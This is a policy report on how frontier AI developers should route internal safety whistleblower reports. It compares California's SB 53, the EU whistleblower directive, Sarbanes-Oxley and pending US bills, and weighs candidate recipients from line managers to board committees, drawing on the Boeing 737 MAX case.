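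The Commission recognised that a subsidiary cannot solve some problems alone. In those cases, the local recipient should ask the reporting person for permission to pass the report to the part of the group that can act. A reporting person who refuses can withdraw the report and go to a public authority. Most serious reports about a model would need to be passed on, because the parent usually trains the model and decides when to release it. Many reports would therefore reach headquarters under either reading, but under the Commission's reading the reporting person would have to agree first.

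If headquarters runs the channel for a subsidiary, it must also meet the impartiality requirement, because Article 8(5) of the directive extends the safeguards of Article 9(1) to third parties that operate a channel for a company. A compliance department in San Francisco that runs the channel for the Munich subsidiary must therefore follow up impartially on the Munich engineer's report. Neither the directive nor SB 53 requires it to do the same for an engineer at headquarters.

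### The Code of Practice and the directive's review

A voluntary Code of Practice details many of the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Providers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

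The safety and security chapter covers whistleblowing as part of a "healthy risk culture". In its examples of such a culture, staff know how to raise concerns and are comfortable doing so. The company acts on internal reports, reminds staff of its whistleblower policy every year, and does not retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks.

The Code does not specify who should receive internal reports. It calls for "sufficient independence" only for the staff who assess and reduce systemic risks, and at some developers those are the people whose work someone making a report would be questioning. The Code's list of signs of a healthy risk culture gives only examples, so a signatory could lack one and still argue that its culture is healthy. An earlier draft had made non-retaliation a separate commitment, which would have been harder for a signatory to avoid.

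The Commission is reviewing the directive. Article 27 required it to report by 17 December 2025 on how the national laws were working and to consider whether the directive needed amending. The Commission held a public consultation in 2025 as part of its evaluation. An amendment could settle the dispute over group-wide channels or define "impartial", but it would take years to affect companies, because the European Parliament and the Council would have to agree on it and member states would then have to change their own laws. Member states had two years to do this for the original directive, and many were late.

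### Listed companies and the audit committee

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has more detailed rules than SB 53 about who is in charge of complaints. It makes the audit committee of a listed US company responsible for complaints procedures. The committee's members must be independent directors who take no consulting or advisory fees from the company, and the committee can hire its own lawyers at the company's expense.

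But the audit committee only has to establish the complaint procedures, and when the SEC wrote the detailed rules in 2003, it chose not to prescribe how those procedures should work. The committee can therefore let the general counsel receive every complaint and send the committee a summary each quarter.

Section 301 is also limited to accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing. The engineer's discovery about the test version does not fall under any of these by itself. The engineer's report would concern accounting if a customer had paid $30 million on condition that the model passed agreed safety tests, and the company booked the money as revenue based on the old results. It would concern auditing if a manager hid the failed tests from the company's auditors so that they would not ask about possible lawsuits.

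A 2024 ruling suggests that weak safety controls would not count as weak "internal accounting controls" under section 301. The SEC had accused the software company SolarWinds of breaking a rule on internal accounting controls through poor cybersecurity. A federal judge in New York dismissed that claim because the term refers to controls over financial accounting. The case concerned a different section of the securities laws, but section 301 uses the same term, and controls on model testing are no closer to financial accounting than controls on passwords are.

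If a developer's annual report wrongly states that it tests every model before release, an employee who objects may be protected from retaliation under another part of Sarbanes-Oxley, which covers reports of securities fraud. That protection does not by itself bring the complaint within the audit committee's procedures. An employee who wants independent directors to oversee the complaint therefore has a reason to describe a safety problem as an accounting problem, even when the accounting is the least important part.

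Another rule for listed companies comes closer than section 301 to requiring a suitable recipient for a safety report. These companies must disclose whether they have a code of ethics for senior officers, and the SEC defines such a code to include prompt internal reporting of violations to an "appropriate person" whom the code identifies. Nasdaq requires its listed companies to adopt a code that meets this definition and applies to all employees. The code must promote compliance with the law, so a breach of SB 53 could violate the code. However, "appropriate" is no better defined than California's "reasonable".

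Anthropic has had to follow these rules since it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, with up to a year to make its audit committee fully independent. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes itself in its filing as a "controlled company" because a trust elects most of its directors. Controlled companies do not need an independent nominating and governance committee, and Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. She is the chief executive's sister. Under the policy AIWI described in 2025, the President receives reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer.

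The exemption does not cover the audit committee. Independent directors must therefore control the procedure for accounting complaints at Anthropic, while the law lets the company send safety reports to its executives. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither section 301 nor SB 53 requires Anthropic to send safety reports to this committee specifically, though its members will see some of them when the company shares reports each quarter, as SB 53 requires.

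### Bills in Congress and New York's RAISE Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls the bill the strongest of the current proposals, mainly because many serious AI risks are not yet illegal.

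The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect reports to a supervisor, or to another individual "working for the employer" who the worker reasonably believes has authority to investigate or deal with the misconduct, according to the bill text from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. This is broader than California's list because the recipient does not have to be a covered employee, and an outsider hired to investigate could plausibly count as working for the company. A worker who honestly and reasonably mistook the recipient's authority would still be protected. But the bill does not require companies to set up a channel, so a developer with no hotline and no designated recipient would comply.

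In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips a recorded vote if no senator objects. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

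Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also offered nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 in July, a week after a vote to begin debate in the Senate failed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Lawmakers were still proposing additions to the final text at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

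Other bills could weaken the channel that California already requires. The draft Great American AI Act contains its own whistleblower protections, but it could also override three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing section 1107.1, workers could gain protection from retaliation but lose their right to an anonymous reporting process with monthly updates.

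Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would make the largest developers hire licensed outside organisations to assess their safety frameworks and governance, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office. The governance assessment could reasonably cover the reporting channel, which would restore some of the outside scrutiny that California dropped. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan has since been rewriting the bill so that it overrides only less strict state laws.

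New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also regulates frontier developers but does not require an internal process like California's. Workers in New York rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which protects employees in every industry who tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nothing illegal has happened. Section 740 does not specify who inside the company, other than a supervisor, should receive a report.

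### California and the European Union compared

| | California (SB 53) | EU directive | Sarbanes-Oxley section 301 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a channel | Large frontier developers | Legal entities with 50 or more workers | Listed companies |
| Subject of reports | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, and of the AI Act | Accounting and auditing |
| Recipient | Not specified | Impartial person or department for follow-up | Not specified, but independent directors set the procedure |
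| Anonymous reporting | Mandatory | Each member state decides | Mandatory for employees' concerns |
| Feedback to the reporting person | Every month | Within three months | Not mandatory |

A covered employee in San Francisco has a right to report anonymously and receive monthly updates, but no right to an impartial recipient. An engineer in Munich is entitled to impartial follow-up but may have to wait three months for an answer. The directive lets member states decide whether to require anonymous reporting channels, and Germany does not require companies to offer them. German reporting offices should process anonymous reports they receive, but they do not have to provide a way to communicate with anonymous reporters.

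Anonymity only partly makes up for a recipient who is not impartial. It can make retaliation harder, but it does not stop the recipient from closing a sound case. With monthly updates, the engineer in San Francisco would at least learn of the closure early enough to go to the Attorney General. The engineer in Munich is less likely to need that warning if the recipient is impartial, but cannot easily check whether that is so.

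A developer with staff in California and the EU could give all of them anonymous reporting, monthly updates and an impartial recipient for their reports. If it follows the European Commission's reading of the EU whistleblower directive, it would also provide local channels in Europe. SB 53 and the directive both allow this combination, but neither requires all of it.

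## Who could receive safety reports: the candidates compared

SB 53 and the European Union directive both leave an AI developer a wide choice of who receives its safety reports, and companies in general choose very differently. Radical Compliance's *New Benchmark Data on Hotline Programs* reports a survey in which 42% of respondents named internal audit as a manager of their company's hotline. Compliance departments and audit committees came next at 36% each, followed by legal and human resources at 27% each. These figures total 168%, so many companies must give the job to more than one group.

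An ideal recipient of a safety report would judge it fairly and could make the company act on it. Few people inside a company can do both, because those with the power to stop a release have often approved it. An engineer who finds that the published safety tests were run on an earlier version of the model could go to a line manager, human resources, the legal department, compliance, a safety executive, internal audit, a board committee or someone outside the company.

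### Line managers

Many workers tell their manager about safety concerns, even at a company with a dedicated reporting system. Boeing is one example. After two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered a review of safety management at makers of large aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, chose a panel of experts, who drew on more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews. The panel published its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

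Boeing set up a reporting programme called Speak Up in 2019. Employees told the panel that they distrusted its anonymity, and they did not understand which of the company's several reporting systems to use or when. They preferred to go to their managers instead.

Reporting to a manager is often sensible. The engineer's manager may see at once why the version numbers matter and can ask a colleague to rerun the tests that afternoon. In California, the manager is also one of the legally safer recipients, because SB 53 clearly protects covered employees who report to their manager.

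But the manager may have set the deadline that led the team to reuse the old results, and decides the engineer's next pay rise. Even a manager with no such conflict may fail to pass the concern on. The panel could not verify that Boeing systematically recorded and resolved the concerns that employees raised with managers. If a manager promises to look into the tests and then moves to another team, the concern can be lost even if nobody decided to suppress it.

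The panel recommended that Boeing document and track safety concerns that employees raise informally with managers. An AI developer could ask managers to enter each such concern in a shared register within a day. The manager would still hear the concern first, but other people could see if no one followed up. But an engineer who only wanted to think aloud may be alarmed to find the conversation recorded, so managers should mention the register before the engineer goes into detail.

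### Human resources

Human resources departments usually have plenty of practice handling complaints, since personnel matters made up more than half of the reports that Stubben and Welch studied. Their staff know how to interview witnesses, keep notes and recognise retaliation. If the engineer gets a poor performance review two weeks after reporting, they may be able to have it withdrawn.

Human resources officers' experience can mislead them when a report is about a model. Suppose an engineer reports that a model's published test results are wrong, and the engineer and the leader of the evaluation team already dislike each other. A human resources officer may treat the report as part of their quarrel, arrange mediation and close the case while the wrong results remain public.

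The human resources department has little power over a release. Its conflict of interest concerns the engineer who made the report more than the model, because it is supposed to protect the engineer from retaliation but will probably prepare the paperwork if executives want to dismiss them. If somebody else investigates the tests, the department could still help by comparing the engineer's pay, reviews and assignments before and after the report, and sending the comparison to whoever is handling the case.

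### The legal department

The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially where the legal department handles reports. AIWI quotes the centre's warning that company lawyers are "not obligated to report those complaints to the government" and must act in the company's interest.

A general counsel's client is the company, not its chief executive. Most US states have adopted some version of the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct. If a company's lawyer knows that an officer is breaking the law in a way likely to cause the company substantial harm, these rules normally require the lawyer to refer the matter to someone more senior, and to the board if necessary. A general counsel who suppressed a report of such conduct to protect the chief executive would be failing the company.

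This helps the engineer when the company and the public have the same interest. But suppose publishing the old results broke no law, nobody outside the company is likely to notice, and a correction would cost the developer a $30 million contract. The lawyer can then properly advise the company to say nothing. Someone whose job was to check whether the public had received accurate safety results would have no reason to give that advice.

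Legal privilege is a separate problem. In 1981 the US Supreme Court ruled in a case about the drug company Upjohn that privilege can cover what employees at any level tell the company's lawyers. It protects these communications but not the underlying facts, and the company decides whether to waive it. In 2014 a federal appeals court applied the privilege to internal investigation records that a whistleblower wanted for a fraud lawsuit against the defence contractor Kellogg Brown & Root. The company's compliance programme also required the investigation, but the court held that it was enough for legal advice to be one of the investigation's significant purposes. The privilege covered interviews by non-lawyers because they were working for the company's lawyers.

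This could matter a great deal if the developer dismissed the engineer and the engineer sued. Suppose the evaluation team's leader had admitted to the investigator that the team knew the results were out of date. If the legal department ran the investigation, the company could refuse to hand over the notes of that interview. The engineer's lawyer could still demand the test logs and question the team leader under oath, but would have to prove again, at the engineer's expense, what the company already knew. AIWI found that OpenAI's 2026 policy does not rule out this use of privilege.

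There are good arguments for sending reports to the legal department. Lawyers know when the company must notify a regulator and what would count as unlawful retaliation, which few engineers or managers do. They also have a professional duty to keep confidences and can lose their licence for breaking it. Attorney-client privilege may also make an investigation more thorough. In the Upjohn case, the Supreme Court reasoned that company lawyers can't find out what happened and give sound advice unless employees can speak freely to them.

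But the lawyer keeps these confidences on the company's behalf. If the company decides to give prosecutors the notes of the engineer's interview, the engineer cannot use the privilege to stop it. Company lawyers usually warn employees about this before an interview, because people easily assume that a lawyer who asks sympathetic questions is on their side.

The lawyers' knowledge is a good reason to consult them, but they can give advice without controlling the case. A compliance officer can ask them whether incorrect test results would trigger a duty to notify the authorities, and still decide independently whether the results were incorrect. The company can also commission a factual account that it is willing to disclose and, separately, confidential advice about its liability. Many lawyers would object that the factual account could help people who sue the company. They may be right, and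 their objection shows why the lawyers who will defend the company should not alone decide what it records.

### Compliance departments

Compliance officers work with many of the same rules as lawyers, but they do not owe the company a lawyer's duty to a client. They normally have a system for tracking cases, and they can ask for documents without seeming to take sides in a technical argument. This general experience is useful because a single report could involve a broken law, a violation of the safety framework and a frightened employee.

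Moving safety reports from the legal department to compliance may change little if the head of compliance answers to the general counsel, who can still take over a difficult case and handle it under legal privilege. AIWI welcomed OpenAI's decision to give its Compliance team the central role, but noted that the policy does not show how independent the team is from the legal department, human resources or executives.

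Compliance officers can rarely stop a release themselves. They can recommend that the evaluation team rerun the tests, but the head of product can say no. The company could partly fix this by requiring that any rejected recommendation on a safety case go to a board committee within, say, two working days, with the reasons on both sides. The head of product could still refuse, but would have to defend the decision to directors.

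### Safety executives

Unlike most compliance officers, a head of safety may be able to understand an engineer's report without a long explanation, order new tests the same day and persuade the chief executive to delay the release. If the report is about an urgent danger that nobody else has noticed, the head of safety is probably the best person to receive it first.

A report that the company has broken its own safety framework is different, because it may well be a criticism of the executive who applies that framework. Even an executive who had no personal part in the alleged breach has built the team, chosen its methods and told the board that they work.

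Boeing placed its Chief Aerospace Safety Office within its engineering, testing and technology function, so the people managing safety belonged to the same part of the company as many of the engineers. The expert panel calculated that product safety made up only about 4% of the annual incentive award for Boeing's executives in 2022. A safety executive on a similar bonus formula would have a modest financial reason to raise a problem and possibly a much larger one to keep a project on schedule.

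The panel's most relevant finding was that managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline could also be responsible for investigating safety reports, including reports from their own reporting chain. The panel did not establish how often managers investigated their own staff's reports or show that any manager had mishandled one, but the arrangement still made some employees hesitate to raise safety concerns. The panel recommended an investigation process autonomous enough for employees to trust that they would not suffer for reporting. In September 2024, the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations (FAA, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024).

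Boeing had already reorganised the management of another group of employees, its "unit members", who check on the FAA's behalf that aircraft designs meet the rules. The change was meant to reduce interference by managers, and the panel thought the new structure was better. But it still left room for retaliation through salaries and through the ranking that decides whom the company furloughs (sends home temporarily) first. For an AI developer, this suggests that a promise not to interfere with whoever handles safety reports gives much less protection if the executives concerned still influence that person's pay.

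A developer could let its safety executive act quickly on urgent reports without relying on the executive to be impartial. Each urgent report would go to the executive and to someone outside the safety team at the same time. The executive could stop the release immediately, but only the other recipient could close the case.

### Internal audit

An internal audit department checks whether a company's risk management and controls work. It is organisationally independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, usually through the audit committee. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes that internal audit could also be a contact point for whistleblowers.

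Schuett gives the example of an engineer who becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power. The research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could take the concern to internal audit, which could report it to the board, and the board could raise it with management. The auditors could also advise the engineer on how to protect themselves. Because the auditors work for the company, the engineer would not have to send dangerous technical details to outsiders.

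The proposal also gives the board a way to check what executives tell it. Directors who are not executives work part-time and depend on executives for information, and Schuett points out that executives may tell them what they want to hear. If a chief risk officer reported that a model was safe, the head of internal audit would tell the board how far to trust that conclusion. To judge that, the head of internal audit would need information like the engineer's discovery that the tests ran on the wrong version.

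Schuett concedes that internal audit does not typically receive whistleblowers' reports, although respondents to the Radical Compliance survey named it more often than any other department as the manager of their hotlines. A bigger practical obstacle was that none of the leading AI developers seemed to have an internal audit function when Schuett wrote. A developer would have to create the department before it could send reports there, and few people know both auditing and AI.

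Schuett also warns that senior managers can capture internal audit informally, regardless of formal reporting lines. For instance, an auditor who hopes for a better-paid job under the chief financial officer has a reason not to embarrass the chief financial officer. Schuett proposes adding external auditors and other outside reviewers. A company could also let only the audit committee appoint, pay and dismiss the head of internal audit, though this would not stop more junior auditors from hoping for such jobs.

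Schuett's proposal would make another conflict more likely, because it would have the same auditors assess the company's model evaluations and check that it follows its safety framework. If they approved the evaluation process in April, the engineer's report in June implies that they missed something. They would also be badly placed to audit the reporting channel if they ran it. A company could handle both problems by sending these cases to an outside reviewer, though this would take longer.

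A good internal audit department may not make employees more willing to report either. *Intentions to Report Questionable Acts* (Kaplan and Schultz, 2007) tested whether the quality of internal audit affected people's willingness to report through channels that were not anonymous, and found that in general it did not. The experiment did not test independence from management, so it does not refute Schuett's argument that independence earns trust. But it suggests that a developer would have to explain to its staff why internal audit is a safer place to report, because they are unlikely to infer this from the department's reputation.

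### A board committee

The board is the only internal candidate that can overrule a chief executive. The Boeing case shows what may happen when safety concerns have no route to the directors.

After the crashes, shareholders sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf. Under Delaware law, directors can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for informing them of the company's central risks, or if they ignore clear warnings. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, that the board did not discuss safety regularly, and that it had no system through which safety complaints would reach it. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), the Delaware Court of Chancery let this part of the case go ahead and concluded that most of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability. The directors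 later agreed to settle for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra, a legal news site.

The court was ruling on a request to dismiss the case, so it had to take the shareholders' allegations as true, and the settlement ended the lawsuit before a trial could test them. The ruling is a warning to directors who have no reliable way of learning about the most serious employee reports, but it does not require a board to read employees' reports itself. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, and a court could easily consider model safety as central to their business as airplane safety is to Boeing's.

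Directors have conflicts of their own, however. The University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) describes an experiment with 83 highly experienced audit committee members. They judged the credibility of an allegation that executives had manipulated financial reports and decided how many resources to spend investigating it. They could fail to investigate anonymous allegations sufficiently, compared with allegations made through non-anonymous channels, especially when the allegation threatened their own reputations.

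The case was hypothetical and about accounting, so the size of the effect may be different for AI safety. But the participants do this job, so the result is harder to dismiss than one from an experiment on students. A safety committee that has approved a release may be similarly reluctant to learn from an anonymous engineer that it relied on the wrong tests.

Directors who opened every report would also spend many hours on expense claims and quarrels between colleagues, because most reports at a large developer would probably have nothing to do with model safety. And if a committee meets four times a year, a report that arrives the day after a meeting could wait three months, and customers may be using the model for most of that time.

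A committee can avoid both difficulties by receiving copies of only the safety reports and every decision to close one. The person who opens the reports needs the committee chair's phone number and permission to call in urgent cases. The committee also needs an investigator whom it appoints and pays, because otherwise it will have to ask management to investigate itself.

### Hotline providers, law firms and ombudspersons

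The argument for an outside recipient is that executives do not control an outsider's career. Article 8(5) of the European Union directive permits outside recipients, and the examples in recital 54 include platform providers, outside lawyers and trade union representatives. These outsiders do very different jobs, so calling a channel "external" does not tell staff who will decide on their reports.

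A hotline provider usually only forwards messages, so the company still needs an impartial person to follow up on them. If the provider sends the engineer's report to the head of research, who approved the tests, the report still reaches someone with a conflict of interest, even though an independent company forwarded it.

A provider can still make reports harder to suppress. It can keep a dated copy that nobody at the developer can delete, and it can automatically send a report about the head of compliance to someone else. The copy is useful only if a second person, such as the chair of a board committee, can see the provider's list of reports and compare it with the company's. If only the head of compliance has access, they can ignore a report as easily as before.

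The channel also has to work, and companies evidently do not always check that it does. Soltes tested company hotlines in the field for *The Difficulty of Being Good* and found at least one obstacle to reporting at 20% of the companies. A developer could detect such faults by sending test reports through its own hotline a few times a year.

Unlike a hotline provider, an outside law firm can interview witnesses and reach a conclusion. But the company is usually the firm's client, so the conflicts over duty and privilege remain, and the firm may hope for more work. Suppose a firm earns $60,000 a year for handling a developer's reports and $4 million a year for defending the developer in court. Its partners would know that upholding the engineer's report could put that income at risk, even if the chief executive never told them so.

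An outsider paid by the company can still be a useful recipient of reports, because the company pays all the internal candidates too. The candidates differ in who can end the payments and how easily. A board committee could hire a firm that does no other work for the company, agree on a fee for three years in advance, and keep for itself the sole right to end the contract. The firm would then be more independent of executives than most employees are, but it would still depend on the board, which matters when the report is about the board.

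Organisations use the title "ombudsperson" for different jobs. Some ombudspersons formally receive reports. Others follow the standards of the International Ombuds Association, under which they listen confidentially and explain the options, but do not carry out formal investigations or accept official notice of a complaint for the organisation. The engineer could leave a helpful conversation with such a person believing that the company now knew about the tests, when nobody had opened a case. This kind of ombudsperson is useful to someone who has not yet decided whether to report, as long as another recipient is available afterwards.

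None of these outsiders can order new tests or stop a release unless the company gives them that power by contract. They also need access to sensitive material. To check the engineer's claim, a law firm might have to see unreleased test results, and for some models the prompts could be dangerous if they leaked. The developer could let the outsider examine this material at the developer's offices, but the outsider would then rely on employees to find the right files. A contract that gives the outsider the right to see documents and interview staff, and direct access to the board, would answer much of the objection that outsiders are powerless.

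### Are people more willing to use an outside hotline?

In *An examination of the effects of procedural safeguards on intentions to anonymously report fraud*, Kaplan, Pany and colleagues (2009) describe two experiments in which participants were more willing to report fraud to an insider than to an outsider, contrary to what companies often assume.

The first experiment compared two anonymous hotlines. One had stronger safeguards, including administration by an outside party, and the other had weaker safeguards and was run by the company itself. Respondents considered a fraudulent act and said how likely they would be to report it. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, respondents were more willing to use the hotline with weaker safeguards.

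The two hotlines differed in several ways, so this experiment could not show which feature had made people less willing to report. The researchers then ran another experiment that changed only who administered the hotline. Respondents were again more willing to report to the internally run hotline.

In later experimental research, by contrast, lower-level employees were more willing to report when an outside party ran the channel than when the company did. The outside channel also reduced the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to report wrongdoing when others know about it and might report it instead. This could matter at an AI developer, where a whole team may know that an evaluation went wrong and each member may wait for somebody else to say so.

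These results do not settle which kind of hotline attracts more reports. Lower-level employees may trust an internal recipient less than other people do, which could explain some of the difference, but nobody has shown that it does. Intentions also do not always predict behaviour, since saying that one would report an imaginary fraud carries no risk. Kaplan and colleagues' experiments are still evidence against the simple claim that outside administration will make people more willing to come forward. They measured only the decision to report, so they do not show whether an outsider would judge the report more fairly.

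Kaplan and Schultz found that people were less likely to report through channels that were not anonymous when an anonymous one existed. Together with the experiment on audit committee members, this suggests that a hotline might lead some workers who would have given their names to report anonymously instead, and directors investigate anonymous reports less thoroughly. Other workers would have said nothing without the hotline, and an anonymous report from them is clearly better than silence. Neither experiment shows how many workers fall into each group.

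Offering several recipients is a reasonable response to this uncertainty, and more than 80% of the companies in the Radical Compliance survey have multiple channels. But at Boeing, which had several systems, employees did not know which one to use. An AI developer could let workers choose whom to approach but require every recipient to enter safety concerns in the same register, which a board committee can read. Workers could then report without first learning the company's internal structure, and no single recipient could suppress a report.

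### The candidates side by side

| Recipient | Main advantage | Main conflict of interest | Power to make the company act | Most useful safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line manager | Workers already go there, and small problems get fixed quickly | May have caused the problem, and sets the worker's pay | High within the team, low beyond it | Shared register of concerns |
| Human resources | Experience with complaints and retaliation | Also carries out dismissals for management | Low over models | Limit its role to protecting the worker |
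| Legal department | Knows the law and keeps confidences | Duty to the company, and may use privilege | Moderate, through advice to executives | Advise on the case without controlling it |
| Compliance | Trained staff and a system for tracking cases | Often answers to executives or the general counsel | Moderate, but rarely able to stop a release | Rejected recommendations go to the board |
| Safety executive | Understands the problem and can act the same day | May be judging their own work | High | Someone else must approve closing a case |
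| Internal audit | Reports directly to the board | Informal pressure from executives, and its own earlier audits | Moderate, through the board | Audit committee controls its head's pay and dismissal |
| Board committee | Can overrule the chief executive | Its own reputation and earlier decisions | Highest, but slow | Its own investigator and a route for urgent cases |
| Outside party | Executives do not control its staff's careers | The company pays it | None, except by contract | Contract with the board that guarantees access to evidence |

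## Safety concerns that turn on technical judgement

The engineer who found that the published safety tests ran on an earlier version of the model can prove it easily, because anyone can check the version number. Many safety concerns at AI developers are harder to check. A researcher may accept every fact in the company's test report and still think that the test was too weak, or that a safeguard will fail once customers attack it.

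Whistleblowing standards were mostly written with misconduct in mind. A report of misconduct alleges that someone broke a rule, so an investigator can establish what happened and compare it with the rule. When a report concerns a disputed risk, everyone may agree on what happened but disagree about how dangerous it is. This distinction is useful, but it is less clear than it seems.

### Where misconduct ends and disputed risk begins

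Suppose a developer's safety framework requires a test of whether each new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. If the team releases a model without running the test, a compliance officer with no background in machine learning can check for a dated result and find none. A report of this omission is about as close to pure misconduct as a safety report gets. But the team may reply that the framework requires the test only for models much more capable than the last one, and that this release was a minor update. The compliance officer then has to find out how much more capable the new model is, which is a technical question.

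Now suppose the team ran the test but designed it badly. The team asked the model 200 questions, the model refused to answer most of them, and the team concluded that the model could not help. A researcher objects that a refusal doesn't show that the model is unable to answer, and that a determined user could get past the refusals. Nobody disputes what the team did. If the framework just requires "a test", the team complied. If it requires a test that brings out the model's full capabilities, the team complied only if the researcher is wrong.

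*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for outside reviews, between compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its safety framework, and adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework and the way the company carries it out are good enough for the risk. The 200-question test could pass a compliance review but fail an adequacy review.

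The concern could also turn out to involve misconduct. For example, an investigator might find a message showing that the team's leader chose those questions because the model was sure to refuse them. The recipient should therefore treat the first label on a report as provisional.

Finally, suppose the company ran good tests, published accurate results and broke no law, but a researcher thinks the release is reckless. The researcher expects outsiders to defeat the model's safeguards within a month and puts the chance of a serious attack at 2%. The head of safety puts it at 0.01% and approves the release. An investigator could interview both for a week without finding a fact that settles their disagreement. Even a year without an attack would be weak evidence of who was right, because both thought an attack unlikely.

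ISO's definition of wrongdoing is broad enough to cover even this release, because it includes acts or omissions that create a risk of harm to public health and safety, including future harm. A developer that follows ISO 37002 should therefore not turn the researcher away just because the release was lawful. But almost every release of a powerful model carries some risk to the public, and the definition does not set a level at which risk becomes wrongdoing. Someone still has to judge whether the researcher's estimate is sound and whether a 2% chance is too high.

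### Can one person be both competent and independent?

The difficulty of finding that someone can be set out as an argument:

1. To judge a concern, a recipient has to understand it.
2. The people who understand a concern about a model usually worked on the model, report to its leaders or own shares in the company.
3. People with any of these ties are not independent.

If all this is true, a company that looks for a more competent recipient will tend to get a less independent one.

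Deciding whether a 200-question test was too weak requires understanding how such tests work, but much of a recipient's job does not. A compliance officer can record the report, protect the researcher's identity, find out who approved the test and insist that the evaluation team answer the objection in writing. Judges without a scientific background handle patent disputes similarly, by listening to experts from each side.

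When experts disagree, a recipient who cannot follow the argument may side with whoever is more senior or sounds more certain, and that will rarely be the person who made the report. The recipient also needs some understanding at the start, because one who does not see why refusals are weak evidence may close the case before any expert looks at it.

Whether the claim about ties holds depends on the company and the tie. At a developer with several research teams, many people who did not help design the test could assess it. Few of them report to the evaluation team's leader, although all ultimately report to the chief executive. Owning shares is the hardest tie to avoid inside the company. Experts at universities, government institutes and specialist testing organisations need not own any, but some rely on the developer for access to its next model. Outside experts also know less about an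 unreleased model than the people who built it.

A tie to the company does not always rule a person out. A shareholder who decides alone and in private whether to delay a launch could easily favour the share price. The same shareholder would have much less room to do so when answering a narrow question in writing, such as whether refusals are good evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, if the researcher and another expert can read the answer. Competence and independence can be hard to find in one person, but a company can get them from different people, as long as the independent person keeps control of the case.

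### Combining expertise with independence

The easiest way to do this is to pair an independent case-handler with experts from another team. The case-handler writes down the disputed question, checks the wording with the researcher and sends it to two of these experts who had no part in the test. They answer separately, so neither can defer to the other. The process might take a few days.

The weak point is that the experts are still colleagues. If the evaluation team is due to review the experts' own model next month, the experts have a reason to go easy on that team. A case-handler who chooses both experts alone may also, knowingly or not, choose people likely to reach a particular conclusion. Letting the researcher nominate one of the two would help.

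Outside experts can disagree more freely, but giving them access to sensitive material is risky. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed firms between 2000 and 2020. They suggest vetting reviewers much as the company vets new staff and logging the files they read. This takes time, so a developer would need to choose and vet its experts before a dispute arises.

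The contract should also ask for an opinion on whether the tests are well designed. By 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to commissioning outside compliance reviews. A compliance reviewer would be well placed to discover a skipped test, but might have no reason to question the design of the 200-question test.

A developer that cannot find a neutral expert can still allow written dissent with a right of appeal. The researcher writes down the objection, the manager who approved the test must answer it in writing, and the researcher can take the answer to someone more senior. Having to reply in writing makes it harder for the manager to dismiss a good objection, and the exchange leaves a record to consult if the model later causes harm. But an appeal alone only moves the decision up the same chain of management, to people who probably know less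 about the test and may be under more pressure to keep the launch date.

### OpenAI's review of AI Safety Concerns

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) has separate routes for reporting Misconduct and AI Safety Concerns. Misconduct includes breaches of law and company policy, among other things. An AI Safety Concern is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, so a researcher who thinks a lawful release is reckless can report it as one. OpenAI also promises not to retaliate against people who reasonably believe that a safety concern needs more attention, even if they are wrong.

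OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary research and launch discussions, because judging them takes a lot of context. If someone escalates a concern to Compliance instead, that team works with subject-matter experts to review whether "the right decision makers" are deciding, or have decided, with enough information. If not, Compliance may take the concern to senior leaders, to the Safety Advisory Group (OpenAI staff who advise its leaders on dangerous capabilities and safeguards) or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under the policy, this process is not a formal investigation.

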